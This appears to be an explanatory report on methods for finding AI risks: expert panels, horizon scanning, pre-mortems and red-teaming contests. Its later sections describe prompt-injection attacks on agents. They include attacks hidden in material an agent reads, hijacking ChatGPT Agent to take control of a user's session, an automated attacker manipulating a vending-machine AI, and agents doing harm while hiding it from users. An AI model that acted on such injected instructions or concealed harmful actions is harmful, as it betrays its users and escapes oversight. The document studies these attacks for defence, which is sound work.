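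The researchers warn in a footnote that the figures aren't calibrated real-world frequencies. They also argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under many risk frameworks, citing two American guidelines on dam safety. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, used the comparison in its announcement. Engineers base their estimates for a dam on records of floods and dam failures. The panel's figures have no such records behind them, so they may be a good reason to investigate further but shouldn't be treated like estimates for a dam.

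The figures also can't be combined into one, because the risks aren't independent. If all 18 were independent and each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Some of the risks also overlap. The researchers say that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, the two risks with the highest chances of catastrophe.

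Press coverage left out some of these qualifications. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) claimed that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The study's 21.5% is the average probability that such capabilities will lead to catastrophe, not a share of scientists. A similar share of panellists, 21.6%, put dangerous capabilities among their top three concerns. The article's summary also described the outcome as harm to humanity or a million deaths and omitted the $100 billion.

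### What a fixed list does to the answers

The MIT panel could rate the 24 risks but not add others, because the researchers wanted categories that were clearly distinct and covered the whole field, and because the survey was already long. It included two scenarios for severity and ratings of seven kinds of actor and 14 industries. The result is therefore a ranking of risks that earlier writers had already listed. Panellists could raise other risks only in the comments, which could not add them to the ranking.

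The severity scale limited the answers too. One of the 24 risks is harm to AI systems, if they turn out to be sentient, but all ten kinds of harm on the scale concerned people, institutions, property or the environment. The researchers told panellists to adapt the column on human and civil rights, and many struggled. One thought it more than 99.999% likely that the risk was nothing, but added that in the remaining cases the suffering could exceed that of all factory farming. Panellists couldn't record that view on a scale that stopped at "catastrophic". The researchers left this risk out of their charts and warn readers not to take its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant.

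Overreliance, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked 20th by severity but eighth when every panellist could choose three top concerns from the whole list. The researchers suggest that people may choose prominent risks outside their own field, or may care about things the scale doesn't measure. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because none of the scale's ten columns covers psychological harm. A panellist worried about lonely teenagers would have had to describe the damage as injuries, deaths or lost money. For the tutoring company, whose users are mostly at risk of psychological harm, the eighth-place ranking is probably the better guide.

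### Other panels, other rankings

People who manage companies rank AI risks very differently. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, asks risk managers, auditors and senior executives about emerging risks every quarter. Help Net Security's *Companies going all in on AI could see their strategy backfire* reports one quarter's ranking, based on answers from 308 of them. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) gives a third kind of list. It asked 53 AI specialists to rate technical research areas by how much each would reduce severe harm and how much progress $10 million would buy in two years.

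| Panel | What it ranked | Top five |
|---|---|---|
| MIT Delphi: 272 specialists in AI risk | Severity of harm from 24 AI risks by 2030 | Dangerous capabilities; competitive dynamics; weapons and cyberattacks; power centralisation; false information |
| Gartner: 308 risk managers, auditors and executives | Emerging risks to businesses, from any source | AI that discovers software flaws; energy supply shocks; miscalculated AI strategy; rivals who use AI better; staff unprepared for AI |
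| O'Brien and colleagues: 53 AI safety and security specialists | Research areas, by importance and tractability | How new abilities emerge as models grow; tests for weapons knowledge; tests for deception and persuasion; monitoring of AI agents; tests of hacking ability |

Cyberattacks rank near the top for both the MIT panel and the managers Gartner surveyed. Both groups also list competition, but the MIT panel worries that AI developers in a race will release unsafe systems, while the managers worry that their own firms will lose customers to rivals who adopt AI faster. A firm that rushed its AI projects to keep up with rivals would add to the risk that worries the MIT panel.

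The three panels answered different questions, so their membership can't explain all the differences between their results. But a risk manager's job is to protect the organisation, which helps explain why none of Gartner's top five risks is about harm to members of the public. If the tutoring company consulted only risk managers, they would probably rank the cancelled contract above the boy's distress.

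Specialists have their own bias, since people tend to think their own subject matters. The MIT panel rated severity only in its fields of expertise, and the researchers note that this may have raised the scores. O'Brien and colleagues invited mainly authors of leading publications in each research area and encouraged them to rate only the areas they knew. Their top-ranked area scored 21.25 out of 25, but only three people rated its importance, all giving it a 5, and only four rated its tractability. If one of the three importance ratings had been a 4, the area would have dropped to third. Monitoring of AI agents, in fourth place, had nine ratings on each question, so its score deserves more confidence.

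O'Brien and colleagues separated identifying areas from ranking them. About 15 experts suggested additions, removals and changes to the list before the survey opened, and respondents could name missing areas at the end. The MIT team could have added a similar open question with little extra work.

Experts' rankings also don't determine how governments and companies respond. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* argues that governments respond quickly to cyberattacks and weapons, which fit the work of existing security agencies, and slowly to concentration of power, which the panel rated almost as severe. Companies also have to decide where AI risks belong. In a 2025 Gartner survey described by Help Net Security, 54% of 225 senior risk and assurance leaders said that their organisations recorded AI both as its own entry in the risk register and inside other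 entries. The share that recorded it only as its own entry fell from 36% to 23% in a year, which is an improvement because a single entry called "AI" doesn't identify a particular hazard to look for.

### How accurate experts are

The MIT panel's forecasts run to 2030, so nobody can check them yet. Experts' record on other subjects is poor enough to justify some doubt. Philip Tetlock, in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), collected forecasts from 284 specialists in politics and economics over about two decades. The forecasts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Reputation is also a poor guide to which experts to believe. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman et al., 2011) found that experts agreed about who among them was best, but their opinions poorly predicted who answered test questions well.

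The MIT researchers accept that their panel may be less well calibrated than experienced forecasters, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, while the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record on earlier forecasting questions, put it at about 0.4%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but the gap hardly narrowed.

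The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later checked the questions that had come due by 2025. The superforecasters and the specialists had been about equally accurate, and both had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given about a 2% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists about 9%, but an AI did so that July. The institute could learn little from these short-term questions about which group was right on extinction.

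Some procedures improve accuracy. In a 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright, Delphi groups beat a simple average of first answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. Colson and Cooke (2017) used 33 studies to compare weighting experts by their performance on test questions with weighting them equally, holding back some test questions to check the results. Performance weighting did better in 26. In forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community funded, about an hour of training in probability made people roughly 10% more accurate. All of this evidence comes from questions whose answers could be checked, often within a year, so it supports using these methods to estimate how many pupils will share laptops much more than to estimate the chance of a million deaths. The MIT study gave its experts no test questions, so its averages count well-calibrated and badly calibrated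 experts equally.

The tutoring company is better placed to check its experts' predictions, because it can see the results within a school year. At the start of a pilot in one school, it could ask its panel to predict how many pupils will mention their families to the tutor, how many will use a shared device, and how many teachers will report a worrying conversation by Christmas. In January, it could compare the predictions with the results, then give more weight to the most accurate experts when the panel ranks the sixty entries again.

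## Scanning for emerging risks

Some of the risks that the tutor's pupils will face next year may not exist yet, so they won't be among the sixty entries that the company's panel ranked. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for weak signals, which are early signs of change that may bring new risks. Zable and Verhulst (2026), in *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI*, define weak signals as early, often ambiguous indicators of structural change that people can already observe but whose wider implications they don't yet understand.

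The Reddit posts in which users mourned GPT-4o were a weak signal in August 2025. They were public, but few readers would have asked what happens to pupils when a supplier replaces the chatbot they talk to every day.

### The stages of a scan

Health services have scanned for new drugs and devices for decades. A scan for AI risks can follow much the same order:

1. Set the question. The tutoring company might ask what could change in the next two years, in chatbots or in how teenagers use them, that would harm its pupils.
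2. Choose the sources. Research papers, news and patents are the usual ones. Teachers' forums and app reviews may pick up a change earlier, because nobody has to write it up formally.
3. Search widely, and record every query, including those that found nothing.
4. Filter out duplicates and irrelevant items.
5. Make sense of what remains by grouping the signals and asking what is driving each one and whether it will last.
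6. Rank the signals, perhaps with a Delphi panel.
7. Pass each important signal to a named person who can act on it.
8. Repeat the scan on a fixed date and compare the results with the last one.

Searching and filtering are laborious. Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues (2025) explain in *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* that news sites rarely let analysts export their results, so analysts often judge articles on screen as they search and can't reproduce the search later. The team built two tools for health scans. SCANAR runs a file of queries through Google News, removes duplicates and logs what each query returned. AIDOC moves items similar to those a reviewer has already accepted to the top of the list, much as the screening software behind the MIT Repository does.

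In theory, AIDOC could cut the reading by about 65% and still find 95% of the relevant items. But a real reviewer doesn't know when she has reached 95%, so the team added a rule for deciding when to stop, and the reduction fell to 20%. With 1,000 articles, she would read about 800 instead of about 350.

Both tools can miss new risks. SCANAR ranks articles higher if several queries found them, and AIDOC ranks them higher if they resemble earlier finds, so an article unlike anything the team has seen will tend to rank low. Reading a random sample of the low-ranked articles would be an easy way to check for missed risks.

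Sense-making matters because a striking signal can mislead. In January 2026, Moltbook, a social network populated by more than a million AI agents, attracted wide attention. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, reports that security researchers later found that people had directed much of the activity. A scanner who passed on the first headlines would have reported the wrong risk. The researchers also found exposed databases, which were a real risk.

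### From a traffic light to a risk register

Zable and Verhulst's own scan shows how a single observation becomes a signal. They held two "forecasting studios" on data access and reuse with nineteen senior practitioners from governments, international bodies, companies and research institutes. Participants first named developments they thought important or overlooked, without a preset framework. They then discussed what was driving each one, and finally tested its implications against their experience.

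One example was a navigation app in Taiwan that showed accurate countdowns for red lights. The government kept the official timings on protected networks and had never released them. The app's maker had worked them out from where vehicles stopped and their GPS traces. The organisers coded their notes from both studios, merged overlapping items and arrived at seven signals. The app illustrates the third, that AI can produce sensitive knowledge without access to the underlying data. Zable and Verhulst conclude that rules about who holds a dataset are no longer enough, and that people also need ways to audit and challenge what others infer about them.

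Their account of the case doesn't include a decision by Taiwan's government or anyone else, but the tutoring company could make its own. It already plans to stop the tutor from bringing up stored remarks about home. But a pupil who starts logging in from two addresses on alternate weeks has probably revealed that her parents have separated, even if she has never mentioned it. The company could add the risk of such inferences to its register and bar the tutor from commenting on anything it infers about a pupil's family.

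The organisers kept developments that came up in both studios and across several kinds of institution, and set aside those that reflected only one institution's circumstances. This is reasonable for finding broad shifts, but it works badly for weak signals, which only one person may have noticed at first. A company looking for risks should keep a separate list of single reports and check them again at the next scan.

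### Scenarios and reasoning backwards

A scenario describes one way the future could go. Planners use scenarios to prepare for events whose probability they can't estimate. Sarma and colleagues compare this to defence planning, in which officials choose contingencies that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for, without waiting for agreement on how likely each one is.

Analysts can generate scenarios systematically by combining the answers to a few either/or questions. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) uses three questions for each class of crisis. For cyber crises, they are whether someone intended the outcome, whether access to the capability is concentrated or widespread, and whether a human approves the decisive action. The answers give eight combinations. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models roughly fits one of them, in which a system that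 few people can use carries out an attack that nobody intended and no human approved.

The grid can only produce combinations of answers to the questions its makers chose. For biological crises, those questions cover intent, access and whether the user has legitimate authority, but not human approval. An AI system that ordered dangerous materials by itself would fall into the same cell as one that waited for a person to confirm the order.

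Reasoning backwards means starting from a bad outcome and working out what must have happened just before it. For the boy's secret to get out, the tutor had to store the remark, bring it up unprompted, and do so while a classmate could see the screen. Blocking any one of these would have prevented the exposure. Monitoring these conditions can also reveal a rising risk before any pupil is hurt, such as when pupils at a school start sharing laptops.

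### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in 2007. As in the nominal group technique, members write down their reasons alone before reading them out, and the group then repairs the plan. Doubters can speak up without seeming disloyal, since everyone has been told to assume failure. A 2010 experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins found that a pre-mortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than listing its pros and cons did. But it measured only confidence, so it doesn't show that the problems people thought of were the right ones.

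Harvard's Belfer Center applied the idea to terrorism in October 2026. Its paper imagines an AI-enabled attack that passes much the same threshold as California's SB 53, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author, described the findings in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*:

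- **The kind of attack** would probably be biological, chemical or cyber, the areas that AI companies and government institutes already watch.
- **The model** would probably be one whose weights anyone can download, or a closed model with poor safeguards. Developers of closed models can combine refusal training, filters and monitoring of users. With an open model, somebody can train away the refusals for a few thousand dollars at most, and Casper says that about 15,000 such "uncensored" models are on Hugging Face.
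- **The timing** could be within months or a year or two, if the risk isn't already here.

The second finding is the most useful to someone scanning for risks because it narrows down where to look. The third is less well supported. Casper notes that open models trail closed ones by about six months in general capabilities, and infers that an open model might match the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas. Hacking may not follow the general trend, but this is a good kind of prediction for a scan to produce because anyone with a suitable test can check it. Casper is less sure about biological and chemical attacks, where there is less open research.

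Starting from one very large attack also leaves out smaller ones. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* describes interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, who said the group had used AI models to make bombs more lethal, study failed attacks and operate captured weapons. The author accepts that these uses fall below the catastrophic threshold but argues that the gains add up. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) likewise urges AI companies to give conventional attacks about as much importance as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

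Other analysts doubt that AI changes terrorism so much. An article in the May 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel, a terrorism journal published at West Point, finds limited evidence that generative AI significantly improves terrorists' operational capability, and argues that they prefer technologies that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts a cumulative effect, not a revolutionary one. The Boko Haram interviews are compatible with both, since a chatbot is cheap and easy to adapt. The interviews rest on former fighters' recollections, which outsiders can hardly verify, but they are reason enough to run a second pre-mortem on a group that becomes slightly deadlier every year.

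### Who scans for AI risks

Several governments have foresight units that cover AI among other subjects. The UK's Government Office for Science has published scenarios for AI in 2030. Policy Horizons Canada asks people to rate possible disruptions by likelihood and impact, and its 2024 list of 35 disruptions included AI spreading too fast for society to keep up. AI safety and security institutes study AI models directly. The UK's institute tests them for dangerous capabilities and published its first report on trends in December 2025.

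The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collects news reports of AI incidents and hazards, and in 2024 it published ten priority risks identified by an expert group. Under the EU's AI Act, scanning can lead more directly to action. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, and the Commission can then investigate the model.

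The International AI Safety Report reviews existing research, so it is better at confirming signals than at finding them first. Its first edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. According to Sarma and colleagues, it needed two interim updates in October and November 2025 because capabilities had moved faster than an annual report could follow. They recommend that monitors track several indicators continuously, since yearly assessments could arrive too late.

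### The evidence dilemma

Scanning can't remove what the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma." Policymakers who act early, on weak evidence, may impose measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait for strong evidence, AI may cause harm before they act.

Acting early can be right even when a warning is probably false. Suppose a scan suggests that the tutor's memory feature is making some pupils dependent on it. The company thinks there is a 10% chance that this is true, in which case the feature would cause $200,000 of harm before better evidence arrived. The expected harm is 0.1 × $200,000, or $20,000. If turning the feature off in the meantime costs $5,000 and prevents the harm, the company should do it, even though there is a 90% chance that the feature is harmless.

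The same calculation can justify almost anything if the imagined harm is big enough. A 0.01% chance of $200 million in damage also has an expected cost of $20,000, and nobody can distinguish a 0.01% chance from a 0.001% chance using a weak signal. Sarma and colleagues make a similar objection to the argument that preparing too much is always cheaper than preparing too little. They add that the costs of excessive caution, such as rules that only large firms can afford to follow, are spread out and easy to overlook.

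One way to ease the dilemma is to agree in advance on what evidence will trigger which response. Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls these thresholds tripwires. One of its examples is an AI that could "dramatically" improve the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state. People can still argue about whether a threshold has been crossed, but they will have already agreed on what to do if it has.

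The wording of that example would be open to dispute. Sarma and colleagues suggest more concrete triggers for revisiting plans, such as an AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself, or AI systems substantially automating over half of AI research. Even so, companies hold most of the data on how much of their research AI does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for metrics that would alert outside authorities when AI systems used inside companies cross regulatory thresholds. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) suggests that even competitors may benefit from sharing carefully defined thresholds.

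Indicators can also give false readings. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 guessed a missing answer option in a well-known benchmark 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the test in training. A trigger tied to the benchmark score might go off even if the model had gained no new ability.

The right trigger also depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what a model has done in tests, even before its release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Help for displaced workers can wait until the labour market changes. Training government evaluators is worthwhile whatever happens, so it needs no trigger.

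### How well scans and forecasts have done

Few people check a scan's results years later. *Ten Years On* (2019), by William Sutherland and colleagues, revisited 15 emerging issues that a conservation scan had identified in 2009. Five had become widely important, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged. That is a respectable record for a scan that deliberately looked for obscure issues, but Sutherland had led the original scan, so its organisers were in effect assessing their own work. The count also leaves out important issues that the scan missed.

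The evidence for AI is thinner. Sarma and colleagues reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Nobody could yet score these forecasts, and an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI timelines had found experts' forecasts indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Sarma and colleagues consider trends in computing power and investment fairly robust signals, and specific dates weak ones. Their review covers when powerful AI will arrive, with little on which hazards it will bring. They state that the review isn't systematic and that language models wrote most of the prose, which the researchers then checked and corrected.

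Finding a signal doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. The preprint *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) summarises earlier research in which foresight exercises influenced research priorities in several European countries but had little effect on regulation. One obstacle it mentions is that scans cover a longer period than policy cycles. This evidence is second-hand, but it supports giving every signal a named recipient.

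A successful warning can look like a false alarm afterwards. If the company turns off the memory and no pupil becomes dependent, its managers can't tell whether the measure worked or the risk was never there. Comparing schools where the memory was off with schools where it was still on would help.

Some false alarms do enormous damage. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, senior officials in the Bush administration were so preoccupied with states such as Iraq that they discounted al-Qaida, according to the September issue of CTC Sentinel (2026). Weeks after the attacks, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States and strengthened the president's fear of weapons of mass destruction. The anthrax attack was real, but the FBI later concluded that an American government scientist had sent the letters. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist.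 Some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members died in the invasion and the civil war that followed, according to *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*, Homeland Security Newswire's reprint of the same article.

The article argues that warnings about AI and engineered pathogens deserve more trust because they come from industry leaders rather than politicians. That is a weak reason, since industry leaders also have interests, such as persuading investors that their products are powerful. It would be better to judge each warning by its evidence and by whether the proposed response can be undone. For example, a company can turn a memory feature back on after a month if the alarm was false.

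## Open-ended and crowdsourced red teaming

Red teamers probe the product itself, whereas analysts who scan for emerging risks look at the world around it. Red teamers may therefore find a hazard before it has hurt anyone. Suppose the tutoring company hires ten of them for a week. It could tell them to try to make the tutor reveal one pupil's stored remarks to another, then count how often they succeed and repeat the test on the next version. Or it could ask them to use the tutor as pupils would and report anything that troubles them. Many of those reports would be useless, but one might describe a problem that nobody had thought of.

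Companies use the term "red teaming" for exercises that test for a known harm and for exercises that search for unknown ones. The two differ in more than their instructions, because an open brief achieves little if the company recruits only hackers, pays for every success, or lets an engineer throw out reports that fit no category.

### Three public challenges

In August 2024, hackers at the second Generative Red Team event (GRT2), held at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event. In spring 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the security company Gray Swan ran a contest in which people tried to make AI agents break their own rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. In August 2025,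 OpenAI asked the public to probe gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights anyone can download. A participant's copy of the challenge rules is online as *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (2025).

| | UK AISI and Gray Swan | gpt-oss-20b | GRT2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Make an agent do one of 44 listed things | Report problems that nobody has reported | Show that OLMo falls short of its documentation |
| People | Almost 2,000 | Over 5,900 | 495 |
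| Submissions | 1.8 million attempts, about 62,000 successful | Over 600 entries, with up to five findings each | 200 reports |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $500,000 | $7,400 paid out of $10,000 |
| What earned it | Mostly the number and speed of successes | Harm, novelty, reproducibility and method | Evidence of a gap between claims and behaviour |
| Who judged | AI systems, with UK AISI's experts ruling on appeals | Seven specialists, three of them from OpenAI | The developer's staff and a safety organisation |

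### What 44 fixed targets can find

The 44 targets fell into four groups: leaking confidential information, adopting goals that conflict with safety rules, giving out prohibited content and taking prohibited actions. Testers could also win money for flagging needless refusals, but they had no way to score a kind of harm outside the 44 targets.

Gray Swan (2025) reports that the five best testers tied on 924 successes each, so they were ranked by speed. Since 924 is 44 × 21, each had probably achieved all 44 targets on 21 of the 22 models and had almost nothing left to win. Testers this skilled might have found something new if the organisers had paid them to look for it.

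The contest did show how often known failures happen and how widely models share them. Attacks hidden in material that an agent reads succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, especially models from the same developer. A single weakness could therefore affect many products at once, and a company that tests only its own product would not find this out.

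*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Under a new rule in 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and also gave the user a reply that showed no sign of it. This kind of failure is worrying because most users read only the final reply. But the organisers had thought of it before the contest opened, and when the targets are fixed, ideas for new kinds of failure have to come from whoever writes the scenarios.

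### Testing a model against its own documentation

GRT2's organisers took a middle course by writing deliberately ambitious claims into OLMo's model card, which describes what the model is for and how well it performs. Hackers had to show that the model systematically fell short of these claims.

In an account published by CSET, the winner of the prize for best single submission quotes a claim that OLMo would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about minorities. One bad answer doesn't contradict this, since up to five failures in a hundred are consistent with it. If a tester asks 100 such questions and the model answers ten, the claim looks doubtful, because a model that only just met it would fail ten or more times in about 3% of such tests. But a tester who repeated the test for thirty different minorities would expect nearly one result that bad by luck, even if the model just met the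 claim. The organisers logged every prompt, so testers couldn't hide the attempts that had gone well for the model.

Most reports failed at the first check, usually because they only gave another example of a known weakness. The majority concerned ways around the safeguards, which hackers are used to looking for. On the first day, the judges introduced $50 prizes for interesting single examples, alongside $500 for systematic flaws. So many people then sent in jailbreaks that by evening the judges had stopped paying $50 for them. But the small prizes may have kept one security engineer from giving up, and the engineer went on to document systematic failures and earned $2,350.

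The judges also accepted only English submissions on the second day, because they had trouble grading Japanese and Korean. That is understandable with 200 reports to read in two days, but the rule would have excluded the mixed-language prompts that exposed weak safety filters in the student audits in Ghana, Nigeria and India.

While sorting reports at GRT2, the judges noticed that the event had connected OLMo to its safety filter more permissively than they expected. No hacker had to prove this, and someone who only counted successful attacks might have missed it.

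### From a report to a changed model card

The winner of the single-submission prize also began by trying to bypass the safeguards. After talking to an organiser, the winner realised that the aim was to attack the claims in the model card. The card didn't cover legal advice, and the winner remembered a lawyer who had got into trouble for using ChatGPT for research. The winner asked OLMo about laws that don't exist, and it summarised them as if they were real.

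The winner's first report contained eight such prompts, with statistics on each. The judges asked for twenty, so the winner wrote twelve more. The developer then changed OLMo's model card to warn that the model may give professional advice by accident and is not meant to replace a qualified adviser.

The hazard was already known. DeepMind's researchers had listed bad legal advice as a risk in 2021, and the AI Incident Database already contained two cases of lawyers who had filed briefs with case law that a chatbot had invented. The report added evidence that this model had the problem and that its documentation didn't exclude legal use.

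McGregor and colleagues argue that the new wording makes such harms much less likely among responsible users. That seems optimistic, because OLMo itself had not changed and a lawyer using another firm's app would probably never see the card. The warning is more useful to the firm that builds the app.

McGregor and colleagues also compare two ways of writing such a document. A developer can forbid each use once someone shows that it is unsafe, as happened here, or it can state which uses it supports and treat all others as unsupported. The second approach would suit the tutoring company because it would give the company reason to review every conversation about something other than schoolwork, though it wouldn't stop pupils from having those conversations.

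### Asking for problems nobody has reported

OpenAI's challenge came closest to an open search. Entrants had three weeks, could examine the model's internal workings as well as its replies, and had to explain how they found each problem. The rules still steered them towards nine topics, including deception, sabotage, data leaks, and models that behave differently when they detect a test.

Judges scored each finding from 0 to 10 on severity, breadth, novelty, reproducibility and methodological insight. For novelty, a duplicate scored 0, a substantially new pathway 5 and a new class of vulnerability 10. The other criteria could easily outweigh novelty. A polished variation on a known weakness might get 5 for severity, 5 for breadth, 1 for novelty, 10 for reproducibility and 5 for insight. A new class of vulnerability that was equally harmful but hard to reproduce might get 5, 5, 10, 1 and 1.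 If the judges simply added the scores, the variation would rank higher, with 26 points to 22.

The breadth scale also gave higher scores to problems that affect everyone. A harm to a few thousand people scored 2, so the failures that disabled testers identified in the DisaBench workshops would have started at a large disadvantage.

Judges need to know what people have already reported before they can score novelty, and Weedon (2025) points out in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* that OpenAI hadn't made clear which known vulnerabilities it was comparing entries with. The schedule also gave the judges only a little over two weeks to review more than 600 entries, by Nils Durner's count in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. Durner, who received an honourable mention, later corrected a chart in his own entry because a faulty baseline had reversed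 the direction of an effect.

Participants have described a variety of findings:

- *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (2025) reports that the model often gets stuck repeating its own reasoning, and that it behaves unpredictably when a request mixes permitted and forbidden elements.
- MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), which also gives the figure of over 5,900 participants, describes an entry on weaknesses in safeguards that rely on the model's reasoning.
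- Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software, won $50,000 for an entry that compared testing a model alone with testing an agent built on it.
- Durner's favourite entry showed that the model could mistake an outsider's text for its own deliberation about policy.

These would all fit under existing headings in the MIT Repository, such as security vulnerabilities and lack of robustness. The mechanism is new, in particular the finding that the reasoning step meant to make a model safer can itself be a weak point. That helps an engineer repair a specific fault, but it adds little to a list of categories.

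### Expert testing by government institutes

Experts with privileged access can find problems that a crowd can't. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an example. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses and acts for its user, and tested it again once it was public. CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities that, under certain conditions, would have let an attacker take remote control of the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

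At first, CAISI's team thought the vulnerabilities were harmless because other protections blocked them. It then found that an attacker could combine the vulnerabilities with a way of hijacking the agent, and its demonstration of this attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

This is the section's best example of experts finding something a list would miss. A conventional security tester might have dismissed the software flaws, and an AI tester might never have looked for them. The danger came from the combination, and CAISI's team included people from both fields.

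UK AISI's work was closer to testing for a known harm. From May 2025 it tried to get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It had access to versions of the models with some guardrails removed, the reasoning of the systems that monitor users, and accounts that OpenAI had agreed not to ban. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some about product settings that let harmful content through without triggering moderation. Although the harm was chosen in advance, the testers found failures in the safeguards that OpenAI hadn't known about. Both descriptions come from OpenAI, which had an interest in showing the partnership working well.

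### AI systems as testers

CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the vulnerabilities, and other organisations have since automated much more of the work. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) describes tournaments in which five university teams built automated attackers and five built AI assistants to withstand them. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports on a contest in which 21 attacking systems and 20 defending ones played 18,422 scored matches. The 21 final scenarios covered only five classes of threat, so more matches could not have added a sixth to the results. Of those scenarios, 17 belonged to just two classes, hidden instructions and data leaks.

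The most powerful tester that a developer has described in detail is GPT-Red, which OpenAI presented in July 2026. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained it by self-play. They gave the attacker a goal, such as making an agent leak simulated private data, and a place to plant its attack. The attacker earned a reward if it succeeded within the rules, and the defending models earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. As each side improved, it gave the other harder practice. Training took about as much computing power as the final training stages of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

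Wallace and colleagues then gave GPT-Red the scenarios from an earlier human contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in far more of them than the human testers had, though it may have had an advantage because its training included attacks on earlier OpenAI models. In a separate trial, staff asked it to manipulate an AI that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three goals: cutting an item's price to $0.50, getting the AI to order an expensive product and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order.

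None of this shows that GPT-Red can find a new category of harm, because people chose the goals, the scenarios and the checks on success. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may find "novel scenarios or classes of attack not considered by GPT-Red".

The history of one of its discoveries supports their caution. GPT-Red learned to exploit a weakness in which a model mistakes outside text for its own reasoning. Wallace and colleagues describe this as an independent discovery and note that other researchers made it at about the same time. But a version of the weakness was among the common ones that human testers exploited in the UK AISI and Gray Swan contest in spring 2025, and the entry that Durner admired examined it that summer.

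OpenAI turned the discovery into a test, in which GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, resisted 95.9%. Automated testers seem very good at turning one example of a weakness into the thousands that developers need to train a model to resist it. The evidence that these testers find new kinds of harm is much weaker.

One reason to expect this is that a system that learns from rewards needs someone to write the test that grants them, and nobody can write a test for a harm nobody has thought of. A developer could still give a model an open brief, such as "use this tutor as a lonely 14-year-old would and report anything worrying", and have people read the reports. Researchers could test this approach by giving the same brief to teachers, hiding who or what wrote each report, and counting the hazards in each set that are missing from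 the developer's register. None of these works tried that.

### Who and what the testers miss

Skilled attackers don't represent ordinary users well. The lawyers who filed invented case law and the pupils in the laptop case weren't attacking anything. Contest rules can give attackers information they usually wouldn't have. Dziemian and colleagues let attackers see the agent's conversation and know which action to aim for, so the researchers treat the success rates as an upper bound for that kind of attack. A small number of skilled people also made a disproportionate share of the successful attacks, so even a contest with hundreds of entrants may reflect the habits of a few of them.

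These designs mostly miss harms that develop slowly. Dziemian and colleagues allowed the agent a single turn, in which it could use several tools. OpenAI's challenge invited "long-horizon" problems but lasted three weeks. It also rewarded findings that a script could reproduce, and a script cannot show a teenager coming to depend on a chatbot.

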